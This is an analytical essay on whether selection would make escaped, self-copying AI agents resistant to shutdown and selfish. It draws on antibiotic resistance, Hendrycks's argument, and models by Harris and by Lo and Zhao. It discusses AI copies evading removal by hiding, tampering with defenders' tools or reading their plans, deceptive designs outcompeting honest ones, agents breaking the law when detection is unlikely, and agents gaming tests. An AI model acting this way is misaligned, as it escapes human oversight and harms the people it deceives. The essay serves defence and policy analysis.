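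The comparison supports the basic mechanism well, because selection doesn't depend on what the copies are made of. But it is a poor guide to how fast AI copies would become resistant, because some differences suggest it would happen faster and others suggest it would happen more slowly.

An infection can contain billions of bacteria, and errors in copying DNA keep producing new variants, so a few resistant cells may exist before the first dose. A lineage of several thousand AI copies that compare checksums might contain no resistant copy at all. But bacteria can't study an antibiotic and work out how to survive it. An AI agent might be able to do that with a shutdown method and send the answer to the other copies. Resistance could then spread through the whole lineage between two sweeps, much faster than in the table.

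Resistance would also work differently in AI copies than in bacteria. Some bacteria survive an antibiotic by destroying it or pumping it out, but no program can evolve to run on a machine without electricity. An AI copy can resist removal only by avoiding detection, moving before defenders act, interfering with their tools, or arranging for something elsewhere to restore it. Defenders who knew where every copy was and controlled all the machines would have little reason to worry about resistance, so the ability to find copies matters more than the comparison with drugs suggests.

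Defenders can also respond faster than drug developers can. A new antibiotic takes years to develop, while programmers may be able to write a software fix in hours and send it to millions of machines. They can also run a captured copy in isolation and repeatedly test shutdown methods on it. But owners still have to install the fix, and many didn't during the Conficker worm's spread.

### When the argument fails

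#### Complete removal

Selection stops once a lineage has been completely removed. Even an imperfect sweep can remove all the resistant copies if there are few enough of them. In the example, the chance that the first sweep removes all 100 resistant copies is practically zero. If only one copy in 10,000 had the trait, the sweep would have a 30% chance of removing it, and the trait would be gone until another copy acquired it. If three copies had it, the chance of removing them all would be 2.7%, assuming that each removal was independent. This is another reason to act while a lineage is small, because it is likely to contain fewer resistant copies.

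#### No heritable variation

If all the copies are identical and equally likely to survive, the Price equation implies that the fifth sweep will work as well as the first. Rana and Singh propose requirements for developers that would help limit variation. These include signed agent variants that someone can revoke and records of each lineage's prompts, memories and add-on files. The records would also help investigators find when a new trait first appeared. But such rules can't bind an agent that has already escaped and can run unsigned copies.

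Copies with identical files can still differ in how well they survive, because some run on badly monitored networks. A copy on such a network will probably find its next machine there too, so its descendants tend to share its protection. Sweeps would then leave the surviving copies concentrated on the networks that defenders watch least, making the agent harder to remove even though it hadn't changed.

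#### Resistance that costs too much

A trait that protects copies from shutdown may also slow their spread. A copy that communicates only once a day is harder to notice, but it takes longer to find new machines. Resistance becomes more common only if it saves more copies from shutdown than it prevents from being made.

When sweeps are severe, resistance must slow copying a great deal to cancel its own advantage. If each sweep removes 90% of ordinary copies, the survivors must multiply tenfold before the next one to recover. If it removes only 30% of resistant copies, their survivors need to multiply just 1.43-fold. They could do this even if they grew at a sixth of the ordinary speed, though not at a seventh. An agent might also be able to avoid most of the slowdown by hiding only when it notices that a sweep has begun.

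The drawbacks of resistance matter more when there is competition. In the bacteriocin experiment, the resistant bacteria grew more slowly than the others. When the researchers added a live competitor of another species along with the same high dose, the resistant share was only 0.3%. The closest equivalent for AI would be legitimate software, including well-behaved AI agents, that kept suitable processors busy, so that slow copies had trouble finding room to grow. This would work less well on hijacked machines, where a copy can take processing time from the owner's programs.

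#### Removal that outpaces regrowth

The share of copies that resist shutdown can rise even as the number of resistant copies falls. *Evolutionary epidemiology models to predict the dynamics of antibiotic resistance* makes this distinction for infections. Whether a resistant strain grows in a patient depends on its absolute growth rate, which can't be determined from its fitness relative to other strains alone.

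Suppose the copies in the example double every three days. If sweeps are ten days apart, each sweep removes 30% of the resistant copies, but the rest multiply about tenfold before the next one, so their number grows until they run out of machines. If defenders sweep every day, and each sweep has a fresh 30% chance of catching a resistant copy, the copies multiply only 1.26-fold between sweeps and the number of resistant copies falls by 12% a day. The original 100 would be down to about one after 37 days. Almost every copy left would be resistant, but the lineage would be dying out.

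A shrinking lineage can still recover if a better-protected variant appears in time. Biologists call this evolutionary rescue. Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, calculate the probability of rescue by rare variants that already exist and by new mutations. The size of a rescued population follows a U-shaped curve over time. Alexander, Martin and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary rescue*, note that conservation biologists want rescue to happen in endangered species, while doctors want to prevent it in infections.

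For AI copies, the risk of rescue by new variants depends on how many more copies the lineage makes before it dies out. A lineage of 1,000 copies with a copying rate of 0.4 per day and a removal rate of 0.5 per day will make another 4,000 on average. If one new copy in 10,000 has a trait that lets it copy itself faster than defenders can remove it, the chance that at least one such copy appears is 33%. If defenders raise the removal rate to 0.8 per day, the lineage makes only 1,000 more copies on average, and the chance falls to about 10%. These figures are upper limits on the chance of rescue, because not every such copy would start a lasting lineage.

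#### How hard to hit

These calculations favour fast, forceful action. Doctors have long had a similar rule for infections. *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens* quotes Alexander Fleming's 1945 advice, "if you use penicillin, use enough", and gives the usual reason, that dead microbes can't evolve. But it also describes a drawback of aggressive treatment, which is that stronger pressure selects more strongly for any resistance already there.

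Day and Read (2016), in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, explain that a high dose leaves fewer microbes to produce resistant mutants, but also removes the ordinary microbes that compete with any mutants already present. Resistance is therefore typically most likely to emerge at some intermediate dose. Likewise, if AI copies have filled all the suitable machines, an incomplete shutdown that removes mostly ordinary copies frees machines for the resistant ones.

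Doctors can sometimes tolerate a mild infection while the patient's immune system deals with it. Defenders seem less likely to leave copies of a misaligned agent running to compete with more resistant ones, because each copy might do serious harm and an ordinary copy might redesign itself into a resistant one. Defenders could reduce competition's role more safely by securing the machines they clear so that no copy could return to them.

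### Several measures at once

Two measures used together can succeed where either alone would fail. Suppose one copy in 10,000 has a trait that lets it survive the first measure, and one in 10,000 has a trait that lets it survive the second. If the traits are independent, only one copy in 100 million has both. In a lineage of 10,000 copies, the chance that at least one survives is 63% if either measure is used alone, but about one in 10,000 if both are used.

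If defenders use the first measure and wait, the survivors can multiply until there are 10,000 copies again, all resistant to that measure. The second measure would then have to stop them all by itself. If defenders use both measures together, a copy that resists only one has no chance to multiply.

*Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy* models tumours treated with two drugs, given either together or one after the other. If no single mutation can protect a cell from both drugs, giving them together succeeds in more than 99% of tumours, while giving them in sequence always fails in tumours of the same size. If one such mutation is possible, giving them together succeeds in only about 26% of tumours, and giving them in sequence still always fails. Most of those failures in sequence come from fully resistant cells that existed before treatment began.

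In the simulations in *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction*, two drugs given together also worked better than even a well-timed sequence of much stronger ones, as long as no mutation protected against both. This suggests that using two moderately good measures at once against AI copies may be better than using two excellent ones in sequence. If defenders have to use measures in sequence, the simulations favour starting with the more effective one, and the timing of the switch has a marked effect.

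A single trait may let an AI copy survive several measures against it. Defenders might block the accounts that pay for servers and also disconnect machines with suspicious traffic. A copy on a hijacked machine that stays silent for a month could survive both, because it pays nobody and sends nothing. If one copy in 100,000 has a trait like this, the chance that some copy in a lineage of 10,000 survives both measures is about 10%, a thousand times the chance if surviving each measure required a separate, independent trait. Defenders should therefore look for measures that fail for different reasons. Searching the files on machines might find a silent copy that traffic monitoring would miss.

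Redesign is a harder problem, because the multiplication assumes that each copy either has the necessary traits or doesn't. If one copy in 1,000 can work out a way past both measures before they take effect, about ten of the 10,000 will survive, however rare the traits were at the start. Acting everywhere at once gives the copies less time to do this. Keeping the defenders' plans secret also helps, because an agent that can read them can prepare for every measure.

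### A lasting contest

Boudry accepts that imperfect removal would select for hardier copies, but still expects a lasting contest like the one with computer viruses. He also points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey. He acknowledges that humans are an exception, since our ancestors drove several species of large animals to extinction. But he replies that those animals were no match for people intellectually, whereas feral AIs would have to compete with well-behaved AIs.

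This is a good reply to the idea that resistance must end in complete victory for the copies. A copy that resists one measure may still be vulnerable to others. If defenders persuade the slow hosting company in the example to act as quickly as the others, the trait immediately becomes useless. The reply is less reassuring about the damage the copies could do in the meantime. A parasite that doesn't exterminate its host species can still kill many of its members, and an organism can transform its environment without competing with its victims in any ordinary sense, as the cyanobacteria did.

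Müller and his co-authors describe the same prospect in their abstract as a "harmful coevolutionary arms race" and want to prevent it from starting. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that because experts disagree and the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, policy should address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. This supports restricting self-copying in advance, but it doesn't show that the worst outcome is likely, and it gives little guidance to defenders who already face a spreading lineage.

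Those defenders depend heavily on how quickly they can introduce new measures. In the sweep example, suppose they switch to a new and unrelated measure after every third sweep, and 1% of the copies resist each new measure at the start. Every sweep then removes at least 70% of the copies. With ten days between sweeps, defenders would need a new measure every month. They might be able to reuse an old one if resistance to it had drawbacks, because selection would favour copies without the trait while the measure was out of use. But keeping a line in a text file takes almost no resources, so AI copies might keep old defences for much longer than bacteria would.

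## The argument that selection would make AI agents selfish

When a shutdown is incomplete, the copies that are hard to shut down are more likely to survive. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, argued more broadly that natural selection will tend to make AI agents selfish whether or not anyone is trying to stop the agents. His argument applies as much to agents that companies build and sell as to any that might escape.

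### Hendrycks's premises

The argument has five premises:

1. There will be many AI agents, and they will differ in their goals, knowledge and abilities.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones.
3. Some kinds of agent will spread faster than others.
4. Competition between companies and between countries will leave people little real choice about which kinds spread.
5. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, and the conditions that make altruism pay in nature won't hold between AI agents and people.

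Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will tend to be selfish, in the sense that they spread at people's expense.

Premises 1 to 3 are Lewontin's conditions, and the AI industry arguably meets them already. Customers want agents for different jobs, developers build new models from old ones, and some models sell much better than others.

The premise about competition is more contentious. Hendrycks supports it with the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess two decades later by playing against itself, was stronger and could learn other games, but its decisions were much harder to explain. Large language models then picked up abilities that their developers had neither planned nor predicted. At each step, developers gave up some understanding and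 control in return for better performance. Hendrycks also imagines a war in which leaders see certain defeat unless they give their AI systems more autonomy, and might well do so despite a 10% chance of losing control of them.

The history shows that developers will trade away transparency, which few customers ask for. It is weaker evidence that they will trade away honesty or obedience, because customers care a lot about whether an agent steals from them. The war example is more convincing, but it depends on an opponent having already taken the same risk. Critics also reply that people could domesticate AI agents as they did dogs, but this too depends on how much choice competition leaves people.

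Hendrycks counts an AI agent as spreading whenever its traits appear in later agents, by any route, so his argument doesn't require agents to copy themselves. If a company sees that a rival's sales agent works well and builds a similar one, the rival's agent has spread, although it did nothing to bring this about. He compares this to web browsers. Google's Chrome was so successful that Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer and based its replacement on the same underlying technology.

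Self-copying would strengthen the argument in one respect, because it would make the premise about competition unnecessary. An agent that spreads through companies has to seem useful to somebody, but one that copies itself needs only suitable machines and a way to avoid removal, so nobody chooses which agents spread. Self-copying could also shorten a generation from the months between one model and the next to an hour or so. But an agent that copies itself exactly doesn't produce the variety that selection needs and that rival companies steadily supply.

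### Agents with weaker constraints

Hendrycks's main example of selfishness being an advantage involves two companies that use AI agents for the same work. One tells its agent never to break the law, while the other tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has all the options the first has and some others, so if it chooses well, it will never do worse and will sometimes do better.

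Suppose two kinds of AI agent each earn $100,000 a month from lawful work. One kind never breaks the law, and the other breaks it whenever it expects to profit. Every month, each agent has the chance to take an illegal shortcut worth another $10,000, with a $150,000 penalty if it is caught. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the expected penalty is $15,000, so neither kind takes the shortcut and both earn the same. If the chance is 5%, the expected penalty is $7,500, so the second kind takes the shortcut and earns an average of $2,500 more, or 2.5%. If each kind multiplies in proportion to its earnings, this advantage takes the second kind from 1% of the population to half in about 186 rounds of copying.

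The agent has to judge the risk correctly, though. If it believes the chance of getting caught is 5% when it is really 10%, it loses $5,000 a month and the law-abiding agent spreads instead.

Copies also share their constraints, so one copy's crime can expose the rest. If a hundred copies all take the shortcut, somebody will almost certainly catch one within a month, and a regulator could then remove all hundred by banning the product. The penalty in the example would have to include the removal of every copy, which might easily turn the profit into a large loss.

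Having fewer options can also be an advantage. A bank may hire only an agent that is unable to steal, so a less constrained agent would lose the contract. This helps honest agents only if the bank can tell them apart from dishonest ones. It also helps only agents that need customers, and copies running on hijacked machines don't need any, so they have no contract or licence to lose.

### How altruism survives in nature

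Natural selection sometimes favours helping others. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed, and sterile worker ants spend their lives raising another ant's offspring. Hendrycks accepts such cases and asks what makes them possible.

In three of the mechanisms he considers, helping spreads if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by the chance that it comes back to the helper or the helper's genes, is greater than what the helper loses by helping. The mechanisms differ in how the benefit comes back.

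#### Kinship

For relatives, the multiplier is relatedness, which is one half for full siblings. A gene for helping siblings therefore spreads if the benefit to the sibling is more than twice the cost to the helper. Biologists call this Hamilton's rule. Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion doesn't depend on this. People and AI agents share no ancestry, and he notes that we are much more closely related to cows than to AI agents. He therefore expects kinship to make AI agents favour one another over us.

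This applies especially to copies. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient of help is than a random member of the population to share the helper's inherited trait. When exact copies of one agent compete with other kinds of agent, relatedness between the copies is close to its maximum, and selection favours almost any sacrifice that helps another copy more than it harms the copy making it. Hendrycks counts this as selfishness too. A worker bee that dies defending the hive protects relatives that carry much of the same genetic information. On this view, copies can be completely loyal to one another and still be selfish towards everyone else.

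#### Reciprocity

In direct reciprocity, one animal helps another that may later return the favour, and the multiplier is the chance that they meet again. If the recipient gains five times what the helper loses, helping leaves the helper better off on average when that chance is above 20%. In indirect reciprocity, a helper earns a good reputation and receives help from third parties, so the multiplier is the chance that those third parties know what it did.

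Hendrycks thinks reciprocity and reputation will sustain cooperation between people and AI agents only while people have something worth offering. He points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens can do little for us. AI agents could still use both mechanisms among themselves and leave people out.

His conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premise that people have little to offer, because it also depends on how much an agent gives up by helping them. A very capable agent might be able to help people with little effort, and a small return could then be enough. But the agent gives up a lot if helping people means leaving them in control of land, electricity and processors that it could use to multiply. How long people keep that control also matters, since for now AI agents depend on them for almost everything.

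#### Group selection

A group whose members help one another may outcompete one whose members don't. Darwin suggested that a tribe with many members ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. Hendrycks replies that groups made up entirely of AIs will do better than mixed groups of people and AIs unless the people add something. Competition between groups can also worsen relations between them. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their own troop but attack other troops without mercy.

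One online commenter thinks Hendrycks underrates group selection. Altruistic groups usually fail because a selfish member gets in by pretending to be altruistic or arises by chance mutation. AIs might be able to exclude pretenders by examining one another's code, and an AI that cares about its aims would be careful to build successors that share them. This might make groups of AIs more altruistic than groups of animals. But nobody can yet read a model's aims from its weights, and altruism between AIs wouldn't benefit people unless it extended to people too.

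#### Moral reasoning

Hendrycks also considers whether intelligent AIs might reason their way to treating people well. He argues that this would happen only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people when AIs apply them, and AIs that know them act on them. A utilitarian AI, for example, might conclude that replacing people with digital minds would produce more pleasure from the same resources. He thinks a better result is possible but that it would be foolish to rely on one.

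### Two senses of "selfish"

An agent is selfish in the evolutionary sense if it increases its own spread at the expense of others', whatever its motive. It is selfish in the psychological sense if its aims give no weight to the interests of others. In a famine, a father who gives the last food to his own child rather than a neighbour's is selfish in the evolutionary sense, but he may love the child for its own sake. A babysitter who works only for money, and for such long hours that she never has children of her own, is selfish in the psychological sense but not the evolutionary one.

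Hendrycks mostly uses "selfish" in the evolutionary sense. He writes that selfish behaviour requires no intent, and his examples include a liver parasite that makes infected ants climb blades of grass, where grazing animals eat them. But he also concludes that selfish AIs will have no motivation to cooperate with people and little interest in human values. This psychological claim doesn't follow from the evolutionary one alone.

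The reader who defended group selection also pressed this objection. People are probably more likely to keep and copy AIs that seem to care about them. If so, caring about people helps an AI spread, and selection could favour AIs that are psychologically kind even though they are selfish in the evolutionary sense.

An uncaring AI could pretend to care. Hendrycks notes that human societies have punished bullies and cheats for thousands of generations without eliminating them, because selfish people can behave well when others are watching. But pretending successfully takes patience, an understanding of the situation and skill at deception. People might be able to remove uncaring AIs before the AIs acquire those abilities.

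An AI that cares about people might also spread more slowly than one that doesn't, because it spends resources on helping them. It could perhaps avoid this by putting everything into copying itself while competition is intense and helping people later. But until it starts helping, it behaves just like an uncaring AI, and the competition may never end. Selection also doesn't preserve a trait that has no effect on behaviour, so copying mistakes or careless redesign could remove the AI's concern for people long before it helped anyone.

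Separating the two senses of "selfish" weakens Hendrycks's conclusion about what AIs will want, but much of his worry about what they will do remains, because an AI can do harm without hostile motives, just as the parasite harms ants without disliking them. But the evolutionary sense is very broad. Hendrycks counts an AI as selfish if it takes over a task and leaves people without work, or if it seems so charming that its users object to switching it off. The label therefore covers both disastrous and tolerable behaviour.

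The objection is weak for copies that spread without anyone's permission, because a copy that nobody has noticed gains nothing from being likeable. Being likeable could still lower a copy's removal rate if the owner of a machine noticed it, liked it and left it running.

### Cowen's request for a model

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had relied on verbal arguments. Cowen wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and that building one seemed worthwhile given that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%.

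Cowen wanted any such model to include two things, one of which is that people will, at least at first, reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them. He doubts that most people want ruthless agents, since most don't look for ruthlessness in employees or research assistants.

People can also use principal-agent contracts, in which one party pays another to act for it and ties the pay to the results. An AI that doesn't mind risk could accept pay that depends entirely on the outcome, which would give it a full incentive to do the job well. An AI that dislikes risk would shirk somewhat but might still do a fair amount of work. If AIs shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, which would select against shirking.

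Hendrycks discusses incentives that backfire, but Cowen complains that he relies mainly on two odd anecdotes. In one, a dog in Paris learned to push children into the Seine so it could rescue them and earn a steak. In the other, people in colonial Delhi bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones, a story Cowen thinks is probably false.

Cowen's ideas fit the AI agents that companies sell today. Both ideas assume that people control something the AI needs or wants. People would not have that control if the AI could copy itself onto machines it had broken into. An AI can also please people without serving them well. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users may attract more of them than one that tells them they are wrong.

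### A model of AIs that design their successors

Two mathematical models published in 2026 partly meet Cowen's request. In Harris's model, AI systems design their own successors, and people decide how much computing power each design receives, which determines how many successors it leaves. A design's fitness therefore depends directly on people's preferences.

A design's long-run success depends on how well its successors do, and growth multiplies across generations. Suppose one line of designs has an average fitness that alternates between 3 and 0.5, and another has a steady 1.3. The alternating line has the higher average, but over two generations it grows by a factor of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, compared with 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69 for the steady line, which eventually takes over. An AI that grabs resources now but designs poor successors will lose in the end, so selection in the model doesn't favour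 every kind of short-sighted selfishness.

Selection favours deception if deception increases fitness. Harris supposes that a design's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from genuine capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate it. He proves that the population's average for each part will approach the highest attainable level. Total fitness can reach its maximum only if both parts do, so an honest design always falls short. If a deceptive design leaves 1.1 successors for every one left by an equally capable honest design, and the two start in equal numbers, the deceptive line will outnumber the honest one by about 117 to 1 after fifty generations.

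Like Harris's result on average fitness, the proof assumes an upper limit on fitness and exact copying. It also assumes that capability and deception evolve independently, so that becoming better at one never makes a design worse at the other. If deception took computing power away from useful work, or if evaluators usually caught it and cut the deceiver's allocation, an honest design could be the fittest. The model therefore shows that selecting for usefulness won't remove deception where deception increases fitness, but it doesn't show that deception will increase fitness.

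Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators. He acknowledges that AIs might still find ways to score well without doing what the tests' designers wanted. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to score well in this way.

High average fitness also doesn't guarantee that the AIs are safe. If each AI does a limited amount of good or harm, and that amount on average depends smoothly on its fitness, the expected benefit to people settles at the level for maximum fitness. But if a single bad design could cause a catastrophe, the harm from even a tiny and shrinking share of bad designs could outweigh the benefit from all the others.

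The model's biggest limitation as a test of Hendrycks's argument is that its AIs never interact. They don't communicate, trade, form coalitions or respond to what people do. Kinship can't lead them to help one another, and reciprocity can't develop, so the model can't show whether cooperation with people could survive.

### A model in which people help AIs recover

The coevolution model by Lo and Zhao includes an exchange between people and AIs. Each AI instance behaves either in an aligned way, spending part of its resources on a service to people, or in a self-directed way, spending everything on replication. Helping people therefore leaves an instance with less to spend on replication. It also benefits every AI lineage that depends on people, including those that contribute nothing, so gratitude towards AI in general would not favour the lineages that help.

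Aligned behaviour can still spread because a single fault can disable every instance of a lineage at once. If people prefer to restore the instances that have helped them, aligned behaviour puts a lineage at a slight disadvantage in each ordinary generation but makes it more likely to be restored after a disaster.

Let *p* be the chance of a disaster in each AI generation, *c* the share of resources that the service takes, and *f* the share of a lineage's instances that behave in an aligned way. In the simplest case, people restore every aligned instance and no others. An ordinary generation multiplies the lineage by *m*(1 − *cf*), where *m* is the growth of a lineage that helps nobody, and a disaster multiplies it by *hf*, where *h* is the amount of help available. Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, selection favours the highest average logarithm of growth:

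*p* log(*hf*) + (1 − *p*) log(*m*(1 − *cf*))

Setting the derivative with respect to *f* to zero gives *p*/*f* = (1 − *p*)*c*/(1 − *cf*), which simplifies to *f* = *p*/*c*.

If each generation has a 5% chance of disaster and service takes 10% of resources, selection favours a lineage with half its instances aligned. When *m* is 2 and *h* is 1, that lineage grows by about 78% per generation in the long run, compared with about 75% for a fully aligned one. A fully self-directed lineage grows fastest until the first disaster, which wipes it out. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run therefore contains both aligned and self-directed behaviour, and none of its members has to care about people.

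#### How much the result depends on its assumptions

People will sometimes restore the wrong instances, and AIs may be able to recover without help. If people restore an aligned instance with probability *a* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *a*, and the AIs' own capacity to recover is a fraction *k* of what people provide, the favoured share becomes

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *a* + *k*)/(2*a* − 1)

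or zero if this is negative. The table keeps the same values of *p* and *c*.

| Accuracy of human help (*a*) | AIs' own recovery, relative to human help (*k*) | Favoured share of aligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 90% | 0% | 38% |
| 80% | 0% | 18% |
| 74% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 25% | 26% |
| 90% | 25% | 8% |
| 100% | 53% | 0% |

Even when the AIs can't recover by themselves, selection stops favouring any aligned behaviour if people fall a little short of perfect accuracy. Once the AIs' own capacity reaches about 53% of what people provide, selection doesn't favour aligned behaviour even if people are perfectly accurate.

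Self-copying provides this capacity, because an agent with spare copies on other machines can rebuild its numbers after a failure without anyone's help. People trying to remove a lineage are unlikely to restore it anyway. The model therefore gives some reason to expect cooperation from AIs that depend on the people they serve, but very little reason to expect it from an escaped lineage.

AIs' dependence on people can also fade gradually. If AIs can spend resources either on serving people or on improving their own recovery, selection favours only the option that gives more protection for the same resources. Growth can have a similar effect if people can provide only a fixed amount of help, because each instance then receives less as the number of instances rises. When AIs can keep growing in number without help, aligned behaviour eventually disappears for good, even if their technology never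 improves.

The mixture of behaviours also depends on the assumption that instances of the same lineage act independently. Identical copies in similar situations might all do the same thing. The lineage then couldn't hedge by mixing behaviours, and selection would favour either full alignment or none. With perfectly accurate help and the same *p* and *c*, selection would favour full alignment only while the AIs' own capacity to recover is below about 16% of what people provide, and self-directed behaviour above that.

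#### Paying AIs in ordinary times

People can also reward aligned instances when nothing has gone wrong, which is close to what Cowen had in mind. If the reward is a fraction *B* of an instance's normal growth, selection favors full alignment whenever (2*a* − 1)*B* is at least *c*. With 90% accuracy (*a* = 0.9) and a 10% cost (*c* = 0.1), a reward of 12.5% is enough. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of human rewards in place of relatedness. Hendrycks is right that people and AIs aren't kin, but accurate rewards can take the place of kinship for as long as people can provide them and AIs still seek them.

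Checking which AIs are aligned takes effort, though, and Lo and Zhao suppose that some people make that effort before helping an AI and others don't. If everyone benefits equally from better-behaved AIs, the people who check are at a disadvantage, and selection among people eliminates them. If they keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only once enough people do it. In the model, willingness to check is inherited, which seems too pessimistic about societies that can pay inspectors out of taxes. Free riding between companies or countries could still cause similar trouble, much faster than selection among people would.

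Relying on AI could also weaken people's ability to restrict it. In a related calculation, people can either maintain skills that don't depend on AI, which reduces their growth by 30%, or rely on AI and suffer badly when it fails. If a failure occurs in 6% of human generations, selection favours a population in which only 20% stay independent. If a fully independent population could cut the replication of self-directed AIs by 50%, and the cut shrinks in proportion to independence, this population could cut it by only 10%. That is too little for selection to favour an AI service that takes 20% of resources. The calculation makes Hendrycks's premise about competition more precise, because in it people lose control without anyone deciding to give it up.

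#### Enough cooperation for people to survive

Some aligned behaviour may persist, but not enough for people to survive. In the model, aligned activity helps the human population grow and self-directed activity harms it, and both effects become stronger as AIs become more numerous relative to people. If the harm from one self-directed instance equals the benefit from one aligned instance, and the influence of AI has no upper limit, at least half of the behaviour has to be aligned for people to survive in the long run. If the benefit is twice the harm, a third is enough. The 38% share in the table would therefore be enough only in the second case.

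These results assume that AIs can outgrow people without human help. If AIs can't recover at all without people, they can't drive the human population to zero in this model. As the number of people falls, they become less able to restore AIs, so each disaster removes more of the AIs that were doing the harm.

Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of values to see how often selection favours enough aligned behaviour, assuming that AIs can't recover on their own. With help only after disasters, it did so in 2.4% of the combinations. Adding a 20% reward in ordinary times raised this to 36.4%, while instead making four of the ranges more favourable at once raised it to 99.7%. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, and these percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody knows how often such disasters happen or how accurately people would respond.

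Aligned behaviour can also decline after people have established it. Suppose people use restrictions to produce a population of aligned AIs, then lift the restrictions and help all AIs equally, whether or not they are aligned. If aligned AIs use 5% of their resources to serve people, and fifty AI generations pass in one human generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 8% of its starting value in that time.

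## Whether human choice would keep AI agents tame

People have shaped dogs, cattle and wheat for thousands of years by choosing which ones reproduce, and on the whole this has made them more useful and easier to manage. If people also choose which AI agents to copy, selection might make the agents obliging instead of selfish. Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich made this argument against Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but deny that we can infer much from this about what the resulting AIs will be like.

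### More and less Darwinian evolution

Lewontin's conditions set a minimum, and some populations barely meet it. Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* places every evolving population in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions are features that affect how well natural selection works. One is how faithfully parents pass on their traits. Another is how much an individual's success depends on its own traits rather than luck. A third is whether small changes usually have small effects on fitness, which lets improvements accumulate.

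Populations that score high on every dimension are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution, and the rest are marginal to varying degrees. Empires are marginal because they grow and compete but have no clear offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal, because they copy themselves without variation.

Boudry and Friederich place AI towards the marginal end. Developers borrow freely from one another, so an AI model has no small, definite set of parents. They also make large changes all at once, while living things mostly change a little at a time. Most importantly, intelligent people decide which changes to try and which variants to keep. Boudry and Friederich think that deciding what to keep matters more. A dog breeder can't control which mutations turn up in a litter but can still change the breed a great deal by choosing which puppies to breed.

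The further a population is from the paradigm cases, the less we can infer about it from general facts about natural selection, such as its tendency to produce selfish organisms. This doesn't mean that a marginal population is harmless.

### Domesticated and feral

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Domestication is a matter of degree. Many house cats roam unsupervised and most choose their own mates, so biologists often consider them only partly domesticated. Animals that escape and regain control of their reproduction have gone feral.

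By this criterion, the AI models that companies sell are domesticated. For example, people at OpenAI decided to build GPT-5 and when to release it. GPT-5 didn't come from GPT-4 making slightly different copies of itself that competed with other models in the wild.

Domesticated animals also show that selection needn't favour selfishness. Dog breeding fully satisfies Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds have become meek and obedient because owners often kill dogs that attack people, or at least stop them from breeding.

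Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses a broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that AIs will evolve, then draws a conclusion about selfishness that holds only for unguided selection. Hendrycks noticed the distinction but set it aside in an appendix because it has little theoretical importance in biology. It is very important for predicting how AIs will behave, though, so Boudry and Friederich are right to insist on it.

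Hendrycks could still reply that competition will leave people too little choice to act as breeders. Boudry and Friederich answer that other risky technologies have become safer despite competition. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators demand it, and an airline that neglects it may not survive. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of legal settlements over the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which revealed serious security failures. Nuclear power also became safer, although some early critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

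AI may differ from aviation in who gets hurt and whether anyone finds out. The people who choose an airline may die if its plane crashes, and nobody can hide a crash. If a company's AI agent makes money by quietly cheating outsiders, the company has less reason to replace it, and the outsiders may never find out. Boudry and Friederich discuss two other differences. Regulators can list the ways a reactor might fail, but AI has too many uses for them to do the same, and developers don't understand how their models work inside. They argue that neither makes selection blind. That seems correct, but purposeful selection can still produce dangerous systems, and they say that domesticated doesn't mean safe. If an army bred AI systems to be as lethal as possible, those systems would be domesticated, as fighting dogs are.

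Boudry and Friederich's reassurance also applies only while people control how AIs reproduce. If AIs copied themselves without supervision and competed over many generations, the two writers would expect them to seek dominance and resist being switched off, which the paper calls a "grave danger to human societies".

### The exchange of 2026

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew almost the same distinction in their April 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. In breeder scenarios, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In ecosystem scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Boudry equates breeder scenarios with domestication and ecosystem scenarios with going feral.

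Müller and his co-authors accept that breeder-like control would make a catastrophe less likely, according to Open Forum, but they doubt that such control will last. Boudry answered their objections in an essay and then in a letter to the journal that published their paper. The journal printed their reply in July, and he responded in another essay.

#### Selecting for intelligence

Farmers have bred cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait helps them escape. But developers select AIs for intelligence, which might help the AIs escape. Müller and his co-authors argue that selecting for intelligence will close "the very gap that enables human control".

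Boudry replies that people have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and that the programs now far outplay the best grandmasters but are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But chess programs are a weak test because they can only choose moves. An agent that writes code and rents servers could use those abilities to evade control, whether or not it wants to dominate anyone.

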